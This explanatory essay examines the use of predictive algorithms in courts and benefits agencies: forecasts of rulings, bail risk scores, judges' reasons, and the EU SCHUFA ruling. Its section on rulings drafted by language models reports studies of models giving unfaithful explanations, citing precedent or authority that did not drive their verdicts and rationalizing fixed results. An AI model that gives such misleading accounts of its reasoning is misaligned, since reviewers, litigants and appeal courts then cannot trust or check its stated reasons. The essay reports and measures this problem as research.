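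5. The judge always knows more, because she has read the file and heard the parties. She should therefore use what she knows, which means thinking about the case as she would have done anyway.

Most people go wrong at the fourth step. Bex and Prakken explain the mistake with an urn that holds 80 red balls for every 20 blue ones. If that is all you know, the chance of drawing a red ball is 80%. But if you also know that someone put in all the red balls first, then all the blue ones, and did not shake the urn, you would expect a blue ball from the top. A case likewise belongs to many classes at once, each with its own success rate, and the rate for a broad class is a poor guide once you know the case belongs to a narrower one. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

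Suppose that 60 of the 100 tenant forecasts concern clear cases, in which the predictor is always right, and the other 40 concern hard cases, in which it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its chance of being right in any one case is either 100% or 50%. The judge must study her case to find out which kind it is. She then doesn't need the forecast if the case is clear, and the forecast is no better than a coin flip if the case is hard.

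This is a convincing argument against treating the forecast as the default result, which a judge needs a special reason to reject, but it doesn't prove that forecasts are useless. Suppose a judge has studied a case and still thinks a colleague could rule either way. If the predictor is right 65% of the time when it forecasts a win for the tenant in cases that judges find this close, and its forecast reflects something she missed, that forecast should move her estimate of the tenant's chances toward 65%. So a court would need to know how accurate the predictor is in cases that judges find hard. Developers don't usually measure this, but a court could do so by asking judges to mark the hard cases before they see any forecast.

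Bex and Prakken doubt that finer measurements would help much. Sorting the test cases by type amounts to building a model of the law, and most legal datasets are too small to include many cases of each type. They also distrust the probabilities that some predictors attach to their forecasts, because a predictor can assign a high probability to a wrong result. That objection has weakened since 2021. In the 2024 term, Stiglitz's Supreme Court model was right every time it gave a result a probability of at least 75%. This suggests that a good predictor can identify some of the clear cases. But there were only 56 cases in all, and judges need the least help with clear cases.

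Another reply to Bex and Prakken is that an algorithm need only do better than people, so judges should accept a better predictor just as doctors accept software that recognizes skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken point out that the doctor and the software have the same task, and that a microscope can show which of them was right. A legal predictor guesses what a judge will decide, which is a different task from deciding the case. If the judge gets the law wrong, a prediction of that ruling still counts as correct.

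This objection doesn't apply to risk assessments, because a bail judge has to estimate whether a defendant will miss court. Deciding a rent dispute doesn't require a judge to estimate how she will rule.

### Three meanings of consistency

People who want judges to see forecasts often say that the forecasts would make rulings more consistent. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, find three meanings in this claim.

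Consistency may mean that different judges would decide *the same case* the same way. A government could guarantee this by ordering every judge to obey the same predictor, but it could also do so by ordering them to always rule for the landlord. Agreement is valuable only if the result is right, and some of the rulings in the training data were probably wrong. If judges only consult the predictor, they face the reference class problem again, and they may also feel pressure to accept the forecast and think less hard.

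Consistency may also mean that judges decide similar cases alike. A forecast doesn't identify which cases are similar. A model that works from text might treat "the landlord received the notice" and "the landlord never received the notice" as similar, although the difference could decide the case. It might also treat two cases that any lawyer would call identical as different because the judges write in different styles. To help with this kind of consistency, the software would have to explain its forecast using legally relevant facts. Bex and Prakken think the judge should then weigh the explanation as she would a law journal article, and ignore that it came from an accurate predictor.

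They add that nobody should assume that judges who work without a predictor are less consistent. A court would have to compare the two.

The last meaning is the *gambler's*. Someone who bets on a thousand rulings wants to be right as often as possible in the long run and doesn't care about any single ruling. He usually knows nothing about a case except the forecast and the predictor's record, so he is right to rely on them. Bex and Prakken ask whether a judge should ever reason this way.

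### Fewer errors or individual justice

The best argument for letting judges use forecasts is that judges are erratic. A predictor learns what judges usually do, so it may leave out the effects of a bad morning or a personal quirk. This is probably why the New York model that imitated bail judges did better than the judges. Suppose judges reach the legally correct result in 85 of 100 rent disputes and a predictor would reach it in 90. A judge who refuses to follow the predictor accepts five extra wrong rulings per 100 cases, and she owes an explanation to the people who receive them.

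Bex and Prakken concede that a judge could in principle follow a predictor if the aim is to make as few errors as possible in the long run and research shows that following it achieves that. They compare this to bank lending. A bank that wants to limit its losses can sensibly decide loans by category of customer, while each customer wants the bank to consider everything about him. In their view, most legal procedures are closer to what the customer wants, because they aim at justice in the individual case, and changing that aim would be a decision for policymakers.

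The contrast is less sharp than the bank example suggests. The five extra people who lost because of judges' mistakes also wanted justice in their individual cases, and they did not get it, even if the judge listened carefully. A better defense of refusing the forecast is based on who would suffer the errors. The judges' 15 mistakes may be scattered among all sorts of people, while the predictor's ten would fall on people whose cases are unusual, and it would make the same mistakes again next year. A tenant with a rare but valid defense would lose every time, whatever evidence he brought.

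The errors are also hard to count in practice. The New York researchers could check whether defendants missed court, but there is no such check on whether a tenant really owed rent. A court could ask a panel of experienced judges to decide a sample of cases again, without seeing the first ruling, and count disagreements as errors. But a ruling based on a prejudice that the panel shared would still count as correct. A court would also lose some of the benefit if judges could depart from the forecast, since most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse predictions when they overrode an algorithm.

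Until someone has done this research for a particular kind of case, the five saved cases are hypothetical, and a judge is justified in ignoring the forecast. The argument for using it could become pressing where judges handle large numbers of small disputes with similar facts and have little time for each one.

### When judges follow the forecast

Suppose 100 rent disputes look identical to a predictor. Judges who see no forecast rule for the tenant in 70 of them and for the landlord in 30. The predictor forecasts a win for the tenant in all 100.

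| What judges do with the forecast | Tenant wins | Landlord wins | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never see it | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Give way in half of the cases where they would have disagreed | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Always follow it | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The predictor is the same in every row, and only the judges change. Its developer could still truthfully advertise a rise in accuracy from 70% to 85%.

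The table doesn't show whether the rulings got better, because that depends on which of the 30 exceptions were correct. Suppose the tenants deserved all 70 of their wins, the landlords deserved 20 of theirs, and the landlords' other ten wins were mistakes. If judges switch to the predicted outcome in half of the correct exceptions and half of the mistaken ones, they correct five mistakes and make ten new ones. The number of wrong rulings rises from 10 to 15, while the predictor's measured accuracy goes up.

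The exceptions also matter for improving the predictor. Perhaps the 20 deserving landlords had all offered repairs that the tenant refused, and the model's inputs leave this out. A researcher could discover this by reading the 30 rulings, but if judges always followed the forecast, there would be no such rulings to read. Bex and Prakken warn that the predicted result would then tend to become the legally correct one, even if nobody could justify it. This could literally happen in countries where courts must follow earlier rulings.

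Retraining can make the loop stronger. Suppose judges defer more to a more confident forecast, so that the share of exceptions they give up equals the predicted probability. At 70%, they give up 21 of the 30 exceptions, and tenants win 91 of 100 cases. A model retrained on those rulings predicts 91%, and tenants then win about 97. After another retraining they win about 99, and the forecast stabilizes only at 100%.

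Real judges would probably resist the forecast more than this. In Utah, the PSA's advice to release a defendant changed only about one in ten of the decisions that would have gone against it. At that rate, judges would give up three of the 30 exceptions, and the predictor's accuracy would rise to 73%. The forecast might influence judges more where a supervisor sees their departures from it, as with China's deviation alerts. A court could measure this influence, as with risk scores, by hiding the forecast in a random share of cases.

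### Whether the law stops developing

A judge in a common law country such as England or the United States makes law as well as applying it, because later courts have to follow her ruling in similar cases. In *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) object to automated judging mainly on this ground. A model learns from past rulings, but judges sometimes have to reinterpret those rulings because society has changed. Treating like cases alike is a basic principle, but Valvoda and colleagues don't consider it absolute. They add that thousands of judges working separately can check one another, and that a single system used by all of them would remove this protection and spread its mistakes faster.

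The objection is strongest for the highest courts. Trial judges are supposed to apply the rules that higher courts set, so a forecast that reflects those rules accurately would not stop them from doing what they should. But the higher courts depend on trial judges and litigants to send them cases worth rethinking.

Stiglitz illustrates the danger with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court held racially segregated public schools unconstitutional. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, had doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which had allowed "separate but equal" facilities since 1896. A model trained on the earlier rulings would plausibly have missed how far the justices' views had shifted and forecast that Marshall would lose. But Marshall went ahead despite his doubts, which shows that a discouraging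 forecast need not prevent a challenge to precedent. Stiglitz therefore expects heavy reliance on forecasts to slow the development of the law without stopping it.

Forecasts could slow legal change if judges are reluctant to contradict them. Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Forecasts could also slow legal change if parties who learn that they will probably lose settle or give up, so that no judge rules on their cases.

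The evidence for the second route is better. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave people with live cases in Mexico's largest labor court a personalized prediction of the result. Settlement rates nearly doubled, and cases ended sooner on average. The working-paper version adds that this happened only when the worker was there to receive the prediction, which suggests that some lawyers don't pass such information on to their clients. Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, likewise expects predictions to encourage settlement and cut backlogs. Stiglitz reports that in an experiment he ran with the legal scholar Benjamin Chen, forecasts brought people's beliefs about the likely result closer together.

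Doubling settlements affects the law more when more cases already settle. If settlements rise from 20 to 40 in every 100 cases, judges decide 60 cases instead of 80. If settlements rise from 40 to 80, judges decide 20 instead of 60, which is two-thirds fewer rulings.

Most of these lost rulings would have been routine, and the parties save time and money by avoiding them. But losing a ruling can also hurt people outside the case. Suppose a tenant has a claim worth $10,000 and a forecast gives her a 10% chance of winning, because an old precedent is against her. Her claim is worth $1,000 on average and a lawyer would cost $2,000, so she sensibly drops it. If she had won, the precedent might have fallen, and 500 other tenants with the same claim, who had no say in her decision, would have benefited. Stiglitz thinks most of the law's growth comes from unremarkable cases like hers, in which a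 court distinguishes an old ruling without overturning it.

Fewer rulings also give developers less data to train on. Forecasts may then get worse, the parties may misjudge their chances more often, and the number of cases going to court may rise again. This would limit the damage, but Stiglitz sees no guarantee that the resulting balance would be healthy.

His remedy is for courts to control the information that predictors need, for example by choosing when to announce which judges will hear a case. Federal appeals courts differ widely in when they do this. The District of Columbia Circuit announces the judges about two months before the argument, partly because it hoped more cases would settle, while the Fourth and Seventh Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. A court that wanted more rulings could announce later. The other measures he lists, unsigned opinions and unpublished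 dissents, could also change how judges decide.

Courts could sensibly experiment with when they announce which judges will hear a case, because the timing is easy to change and to change back. Delaying the announcement would do little in the Supreme Court, where everybody knows which justices will sit. It also withholds from the parties one of the facts that most affects their chances, and ordinary people need to know where they stand. Stiglitz accepts that drawback and argues that the best amount of predictability lies somewhere between none and total.

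### Forecasting judges to check them

Legal scholars have also objected to predicting judges' rulings at all. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare it to forecasting the path of a storm. The forecaster treats a judge as a black box that turns briefs into rulings, and does not consider whether the arguments are good.

Pasquale and Cashwell mainly criticize a 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues, which counted words and short phrases without regard to their meaning. For claims about private and family life, the group of words that best predicted the result included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Aletras and colleagues had suggested that such a model could help the court decide which applications to hear first. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that it might favor applicants with sons over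 those with daughters, or Russians over Poles, even though everyone has a right to a hearing on the merits of their own case.

Language models now handle meaning far better than word counts do, so this part of the critique is weaker now, but the part about bias still applies. If judges have treated a group of people unfairly, a better predictor will forecast the unfairness more accurately. Lawyers who buy the forecasts may then turn away clients from that group, even those with good claims, and the court will never get the chance to correct itself. Pasquale and Cashwell also expect richer litigants to buy the best tools. They want both sides to have access to any technology that heavily influences a case, and anyone who uses it in litigation to tell the judge and the other side. The Mexican experiment is a counterexample on inequality, because the researchers gave the forecast to workers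 as well as employers.

Daniel Chen agrees that an accurate predictor will reproduce bias, but sees that as a reason to build one. A model that predicts rulings well has to include factors that should not matter, so researchers can use it to identify them. Some of his evidence comes from US immigration courts, where asylum seekers without a lawyer were 3.7 percentage points more likely to win if the local professional football team had won its game than if it had lost. The effect practically disappeared when a lawyer was present.

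Chen also treats predictability as a warning sign. Immigration judges grant asylum in about 35% of cases, so always forecasting a refusal would be right about 65% of the time. A model that used only what was known on the day a case opened was right 78% of the time, and one that used everything known by the end was right only 82% of the time. Some judges almost always granted asylum or almost always refused it, which suggests they may have decided before the hearing. An early forecast can also be accurate for a good reason, such as a war in the applicant's country. But that reason should apply to every judge who hears such cases, so large differences in predictability between judges of the same court are harder to excuse.

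Chen's findings could also support following a forecast, since a judge influenced by football is plainly erratic. But they support it only if someone first removes the irrelevant influences from the predictor, which Chen says people who want to replace judges with machines would have to do. Deciding which influences are irrelevant is a legal judgment, and measuring the predictor's accuracy cannot settle it.

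The two positions are compatible if judges see the analysis after they have ruled. Once a year, a court could show each immigration judge how her past decisions varied with the time of day or the presence of a lawyer. She would learn about her habits without seeing a forecast for any pending case, so the forecast could not cause the ruling it predicted. Bex and Prakken, who would keep bare forecasts away from judges in individual cases, accept that studying a series of past rulings for bias may be worthwhile. The court would have to keep the results from anyone who controls the judge's promotion, or she might start ruling to suit the statistics.

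## Giving reasons for a decision based on a prediction

A *legal reason* is a consideration that the law allows to count for or against a decision, such as a missed hearing in a bail case or an unpaid month in a rent dispute. A *cause* is anything that made the decision more likely. For example, if an immigration judge's rulings vary with local football results, the result of a game may be a cause of her ruling, but it cannot justify the ruling, and she would never mention it in her decision.

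An *explanation of a model's output* is different from a legal reason for a decision. "A past jail sentence added two points" explains a total on the PSA, but it supports stricter bail only if the law lets the judge hold the past sentence against the defendant. For models that work from text, explanations and legal reasons can differ widely. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), the experts disputed the passages that these techniques picked out to explain how a model had classified cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

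A *rationalization* is a reason that someone finds for a decision after making it on other grounds. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal scholar Schauer (2009) calls it almost conventional wisdom that judicial opinions present choices as if earlier cases had compelled them. A rationalization can still be a sound legal reason. Suppose a judge sets bail because she dislikes a defendant's manner, then notices in the file that he missed two hearings. The missed hearings are relevant even though she noticed them after deciding. The problem is that she would have looked for another reason if he had attended them.

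### What reasons are for

Writing down reasons can change a judge's mind. Schauer notes that judges talk about judgments that "will not write", meaning that the legal support for the result they wanted turned out to be too weak. This can happen even to a judge who chose the result first and then looked for reasons to justify it.

Reasons also make a hearing worth having. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Fuller (1978) argued that voters and traders can act on preference alone, but people take part in a court case by presenting evidence and arguments. If the judge then decides on no rational ground, the hearing was a farce. A stated reason lets the loser see which argument failed and gives an appeal court reasoning to check.

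Finally, giving a reason commits a court to treating later cases the same way when the reason also applies to them. If a man carries an umbrella because the forecast is for rain, he implies that he would do so on any day with that forecast. Schauer, restating an argument he published in 1995, says that judges' reasons work the same way, and he compares giving a reason to making a promise. When California's supreme court refused to treat the sand pile that had killed a boy as an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard that lures children), it gave reasons that applied to sand piles in general. A court can later decide that a new case is different, but it has to explain why.

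### The argument that scores erode reasons

A judge who relies on a score may stop giving reasons of this kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. A court that decides against somebody must justify the decision with reasons that apply to that person.
2. "People with your score were often rearrested" is not such a reason, because it is about other people.
3. When judges rely on scores, statements about other people take the place of reasons about the defendant.
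4. Reliance on scores therefore deprives defendants of the reasons that courts owe them.

The duty to give reasons has large exceptions. Juries don't give reasons, and the US Supreme Court typically refuses requests for review without explanation. In its 2006 term, the Court received 8,922 requests and decided 73 cases with full opinions. Reasoned argument is also poorly suited to some decisions. Fuller calls a problem *polycentric* when each part of the answer affects all the others, as when two museums must divide a collection of paintings. The queue for housing is polycentric because each applicant's place depends on everyone else's score.

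The duty to give reasons is much firmer where the state takes away liberty or a benefit. Federal judges must state in open court their reasons for a sentence, and Mashaw (2012) describes reason-giving as a common and important feature of administrative law in the United States and the European Union. The argument's premise therefore holds for most decisions in which risk scores matter.

The claim that a group's record gives no information about an individual is weaker. Loomis made this argument about COMPAS, objecting that the judge had relied on the risk posed by defendants like him instead of considering him as an individual. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Indiana appeals court worried that a standardized scoring model undercut the judge's duty to craft an individual sentence, but the state's supreme court allowed scores as a supplement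 to other evidence.

Bail law requires judges to predict what a defendant will do, and nobody can predict one person's conduct without drawing on what other people have done. A judge who says "you missed two hearings, so you may miss another" makes the same generalization as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), but knows less about how often it holds. Schauer shows that every reason is broader than the case it decides. The same is true of every precedent and sentencing guideline, so generality is not a valid objection to using a score.

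The objection is much stronger in sentencing. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) describes the *retributivist* view of punishment, which holds that people must break the law, not merely be at risk of breaking it, before they lose the right to determine their own future. On this view, even a perfectly accurate score is the wrong kind of reason for a longer sentence. The fact that people with the same score were often rearrested can therefore be a fair reason to require a weekly check-in, but it is a bad reason to add a year in prison.

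### Whether judges gave their real reasons before

The claim that scores displace individual reasons depends on judges having given their real reasons before, and an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gives reason to doubt that they did. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes the experiment in detail. Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The difference was legally irrelevant, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unrepentant defendant's conviction. None of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

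Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent that the judges received, which made no detectable difference to their decisions, although 61% of them cited precedent. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite decision. The judges had only an hour and were working in an unfamiliar area of law, and with only 31 of them, the true effect of sympathy could be anywhere from 8 to 61 percentage points. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a judge's stated reasons can leave out something that influenced the decision.

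Bail decisions may also follow unstated formulas. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's record. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions. That figure overstates how predictable the decisions were, because they had first removed the roughly 18% of cases that no good tree could predict. Age mattered for every magistrate, but other factors varied, and two magistrates with similar cases agreed only about 55% of the time.

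A published table of points is fairly transparent. A defendant who learns that a pending charge added three points to his PSA score can show that the prosecutor dropped it last week. He can't do the same with a formula that a magistrate follows without writing it down, or with a secret tool like COMPAS. The Utah trial also showed that judges often depart from recommendations, so scores can hardly have replaced all their other reasons. The erosion argument is therefore better as a warning about secret scores and unexplained reliance on scores than as an objection to every tool.

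### Same score, different people

A score alone can still be a poor reason for a decision. Under the PSA's published rules, these three defendants, none of whom faces a violent charge, get identical results.

| Defendant | What earns the points | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 41 | A misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence to incarceration | 1 | 3 | 1 |
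| Aged 21 | A misdemeanor conviction and his age | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 30 | Another charge pending, no convictions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three men have a score of 2 for missed court, a score of 3 for new arrest, and no violence flag. But the oldest man's points come from things a court has found he did, while two of the youngest man's three points for new arrest come from his age. All of the third man's points come from an accusation that no court has tested. A judge who writes only "new-arrest score of 3" gives all three the same reason, and none of them can tell from it what to dispute.

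Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* calls the maxim that like cases should be treated alike largely useless without some standard of likeness. A judge who relies on a risk score treats cases as alike when their estimated risk is equal. That standard is sensible for deciding who should get a court reminder, but bad for deciding who deserves more punishment.

The 21-year-old's case shows why. If he were 23 with the same record, he would have one point for new arrest instead of three, and his score would be 2. By New Mexico's figures, his youth raises his estimated chance of a new arrest or charge from about 12% to 20%. But youth also counts in his favor when a judge decides how much he is to blame, and Virginia's judges treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge who sees only his total score cannot tell how much of it comes from his age. If she can see the points, she can at least leave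 out those for age when she decides how much punishment he deserves.

Judges who decide without such a rule don't agree on the matter either. In Harris County, the decision trees for two of the magistrates produced opposite results in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. A young defendant's chance of release depended heavily on which of the two magistrates he got, and he would have had no way of knowing that.

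Harris County's magistrates write their reasons on forms, which can include details that a score leaves out. Two cases with the same class of family-assault charge looked alike in the recorded data. One defendant had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate released him on a *personal bond*, which requires no money up front. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required money. On another form, the magistrate noted that a defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

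Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 decisions that their trees could not predict, and traced every failure to form errors, offenses recorded in other counties or details missing from the data. They call such cases noise, which is reasonable for building a model. But a missing detail such as how badly a man hurt his family is one of the best legal reasons a bail judge can have for a decision.

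The forms suggest a simple practice for courts that use scores. The judge can state the facts behind the score, explain why the law makes them relevant, and add anything relevant that the tool did not count. For example, "You missed two hearings last year, and you have given no explanation" is a much fuller reason than "You scored 4."

### Whether written reasons have changed

If judges were using scores in place of reasons, their written reasons should have become shorter or more alike in places that adopted a tool. No published study appears to have checked this. The modest effects Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found were on judges' decisions rather than their justifications. Many bail decisions, such as Kentucky's telephone rulings, have no written reasons to compare.

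Kentucky's rule shows how reason-giving could erode. Only judges who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, so it became easier to follow the recommendation and say nothing. A court could avoid this by asking judges for the same short explanation whether they follow the recommendation or override it.

The claim that scores have made judges' reasons worse is plausible but untested, and testing it would be fairly easy. If the judges in a trial like Utah's also filled in a form like Harris County's, researchers could check whether reasons written with a score differ from those written without one in length, repeated phrases and facts specific to the defendant.

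### Rulings drafted by language models

A language model can produce the reasons as well as the result. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise before issuing it.

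Judges have long signed opinions drafted by law clerks. The important question is whether the reviewer can tell a good draft from a bad one. Language models write reasons that look right. Posner and Saran ran the war crimes appeal through GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 100 times. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and its reasons never contradicted its decision. Unlike the judges, it tended to follow the precedent, and it ignored sympathy. Many other models gave largely the same result. In a follow-up on a different dispute, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran found no logical errors in GPT's legal explanations.

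Two other tests in *Judge AI* are more troubling. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It still didn't favor the sympathetic defendant, but precedent no longer had a detectable effect on its decisions, even though it cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. They then asked it to decide one version of the case according to each of five legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only the justification. When told to decide as a *legal realist*, who lets policy and morality override formal rules, it used policy arguments to defend the formal rule. This closely resembles textbook rationalization, although applying each philosophy honestly might also have led to the same result.

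Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to change the stated reason and see whether the answer changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran this test on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. For example, they asked whether the facts of a case violated the right to private life, then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. When required to name the governing authority, each model named the right one in 67% to 100% of its answers. But for this pair of questions, the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model.

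These figures overstate the problem, because half of the sampled cases involved no violation of the first right, and "no violation" could be the correct answer to both questions. Even a perfect lawyer might change her verdict only about half the time. Another check by Sadhu and colleagues shows a clearer problem, because five of the models changed between 14% and 23% of their verdicts when the question was reworded but kept its meaning. Nothing legally relevant had changed, so the stated reasons could not have settled the result in those cases. The test used only 30 cases per model, and the models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

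Changing a decisive fact is a fairer test because the correct answer must also change. In *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal judgments, lawyers edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. A small general model changed its charge, sentence or cited law in the legally expected direction in 43% of cases. Ordinary training on worked examples raised that share to 61%, and the study's proposed method raised it to 83%.

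The way the worked examples were written also mattered. When another model wrote them already knowing the answer, the reasoning ran backward from the verdict. Examples that had to reason forward from the facts produced better sentence predictions and more consistent changes. Developers can therefore measure and improve faithfulness, but even the best version failed to respond properly to about one in six decisive facts.

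A human reviewer is unlikely to catch such failures by reading the draft. Law students rated GPT-5.4's wrong predictions of human rights rulings almost as thorough as its correct ones, and a rationalization can look legally sound. Before adopting a drafting tool, an arbitration provider or court could instead run the edited-fact test on its own kind of dispute. It could also ask the reviewer to write down a provisional decision before opening the draft, so that she weighs the model's reasons against her own.

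A sound reason is useful to the losing party and the appeal court whatever produced it. Unfaithful reasons do the most harm to the commitment that Schauer describes, because nobody can rely on a reason that did not drive one result to predict the next. A model whose verdict varies with the wording of the question also cannot treat like cases alike. A human judge's hidden motives cause the same problem, and the 31 federal judges did not meet this standard either. It may still be fair to hold software to it, because a judge has signed her reasons and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case.

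### Chandrachud's five tests

D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said in a speech on November 28, 2026 that "the decision and the reasons for it must belong to the judge" (IANS, *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases*, 2026). He argued that a language model cannot be held accountable through appeals and does not carry a judge's constitutional responsibility. India has more than 56 million pending cases, and he supported using AI for transcription, translation and scheduling, but said that people must check every citation it generates.

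Jha's *Bail can't be based on probability scores* lists five tests that Chandrachud proposed for AI in courtrooms. Humans must keep control of judicial decisions. Courts must not use AI-based probability scores in matters of personal liberty. They must tell the parties whenever they use AI in a case. The technology must reach people without digital access, and secure systems must protect court data. In his view, a tool that fails any one of them has no place in the courtroom.

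The ban on probability scores is the most open to dispute of the five. If it covers simple statistical tools, it would keep the PSA out of bail hearings, although a defendant can check the PSA's arithmetic by hand. The other tests would still let a language model draft the bail order if a judge made the decision and the court told the defendant about the model's use. On the evidence so far, such a draft is much harder to check than a PSA score. Banning scores would not remove prediction from bail, because a judge who must consider flight or danger would still make a forecast, perhaps using an unwritten formula like those in Harris County.

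The ban makes more sense for tools whose workings are secret, and for sentencing, where a forecast is the wrong kind of reason for more punishment. For bail, a narrower rule would serve Chandrachud's purpose better. It would let a judge use a score only if she can state the facts behind it, explain why the law makes them relevant, and hear the defendant's answer before deciding.

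## Benefits scoring and the line between advice and decision

A bail judge signs the order herself, so it is clear who made the decision. In a benefits agency, a computer may score the claim, a caseworker read the score, an investigator check the claimant's bank statements, and another official sign the letter that stops the payment. If those officials would have done the opposite with a different score, the score determined the outcome, even though the agency can truthfully say that a person decided and that the score was only advice.

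Agencies have good reasons to score applicants. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of everybody who applied for welfare, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers later chose whom to investigate, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications. If scoring made those choices more accurate, fewer honest people would face an intrusive check, and the city expected it to save €2.4 million a year. Scoring can also apply one standard where caseworkers differ, and it can help an agency with a backlog find the easy cases.

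### The SCHUFA ruling

The line between advice and decision matters in European Union law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score (85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023)) and described its method in general terms. It refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that only its customers made the loan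 decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defense. It reasoned as follows:

1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which nobody disputed.
3. The score significantly affected OQ, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
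4. Producing the score was therefore itself an automated decision.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

A score that counts as a decision is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorized SCHUFA's scores.

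The line is hard to draw because the same score can be a decision in one place and not in another. Suppose one bank refuses every applicant who scores below 90%, while a second considers the score alongside payslips and lends to half of the applicants below 90%. SCHUFA's score decides the application at the first bank but not at the second. As Verfassungsblog points out, SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it knows how its customers will use the scores. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision. A benefits agency has less need for such a broad rule, since it usually knows how its own staff use a score.

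Regulators have begun to enforce the ruling. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents.

### Four tests

An agency needs some way to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. It can check how often staff depart from the score, how long they spend on each case, what information they can see, and who has to prove what.

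The most obvious measure is how often officials depart from the score, but a low rate is ambiguous. If officials agree with a score 98% of the time, they may be obeying it, or the score may be very good. An agency can distinguish the two by hiding the score in a random share of cases, as the Dane County bail trial did. It can also add invented files with false flags to caseworkers' queues. If caseworkers clear 90 out of 100 such files, they are reading them, but if they clear only five, they are following the flags.

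Time limits how much anyone can disagree with a flag. A caseworker who gets 60 flagged files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to check a sum but not to phone an employer and wait for an answer.

The official needs to see the facts behind the score to find mistakes in it. She also needs information the score leaves out, because without it she has no ground for departing from a correctly calculated score.

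The easiest way to tell who bears the burden of proof is to ask what happens if neither the claimant nor the official does anything after the score appears. If the payment continues, the score has raised a suspicion that somebody still has to confirm. If the payment stops or a debt arises, the score was the decision, and whatever the claimant does next is in effect an appeal.

The burden of proof is probably the best test to start with, because the agency's own rules usually show who bears it. But staff can ignore good rules, so officials' departures from the score are better evidence of what happens in practice. A strong result on one test doesn't make up for a bad one on another. For example, having an hour to review each file is of little use to an official who can see only the words "high risk".

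It also matters which decision the tests are applied to. An official may decide carefully whether to stop a payment, but only after a score has determined who is investigated. An investigation can involve a check of bank records, an interview at city hall and an unannounced visit to the claimant's home. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the investigation could significantly affect the claimant even if the payment never stops.

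### Austria's job-chances score

Austrian courts applied the SCHUFA ruling to AMAS, a model built by the country's public employment service, and reached opposite conclusions about it. AMAS predicted how likely a job seeker was to be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health problems and caring duties. Advisers were to use the result to put each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. People in the low group could get 90 to 95% of the support on offer, but not the expensive specialized training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

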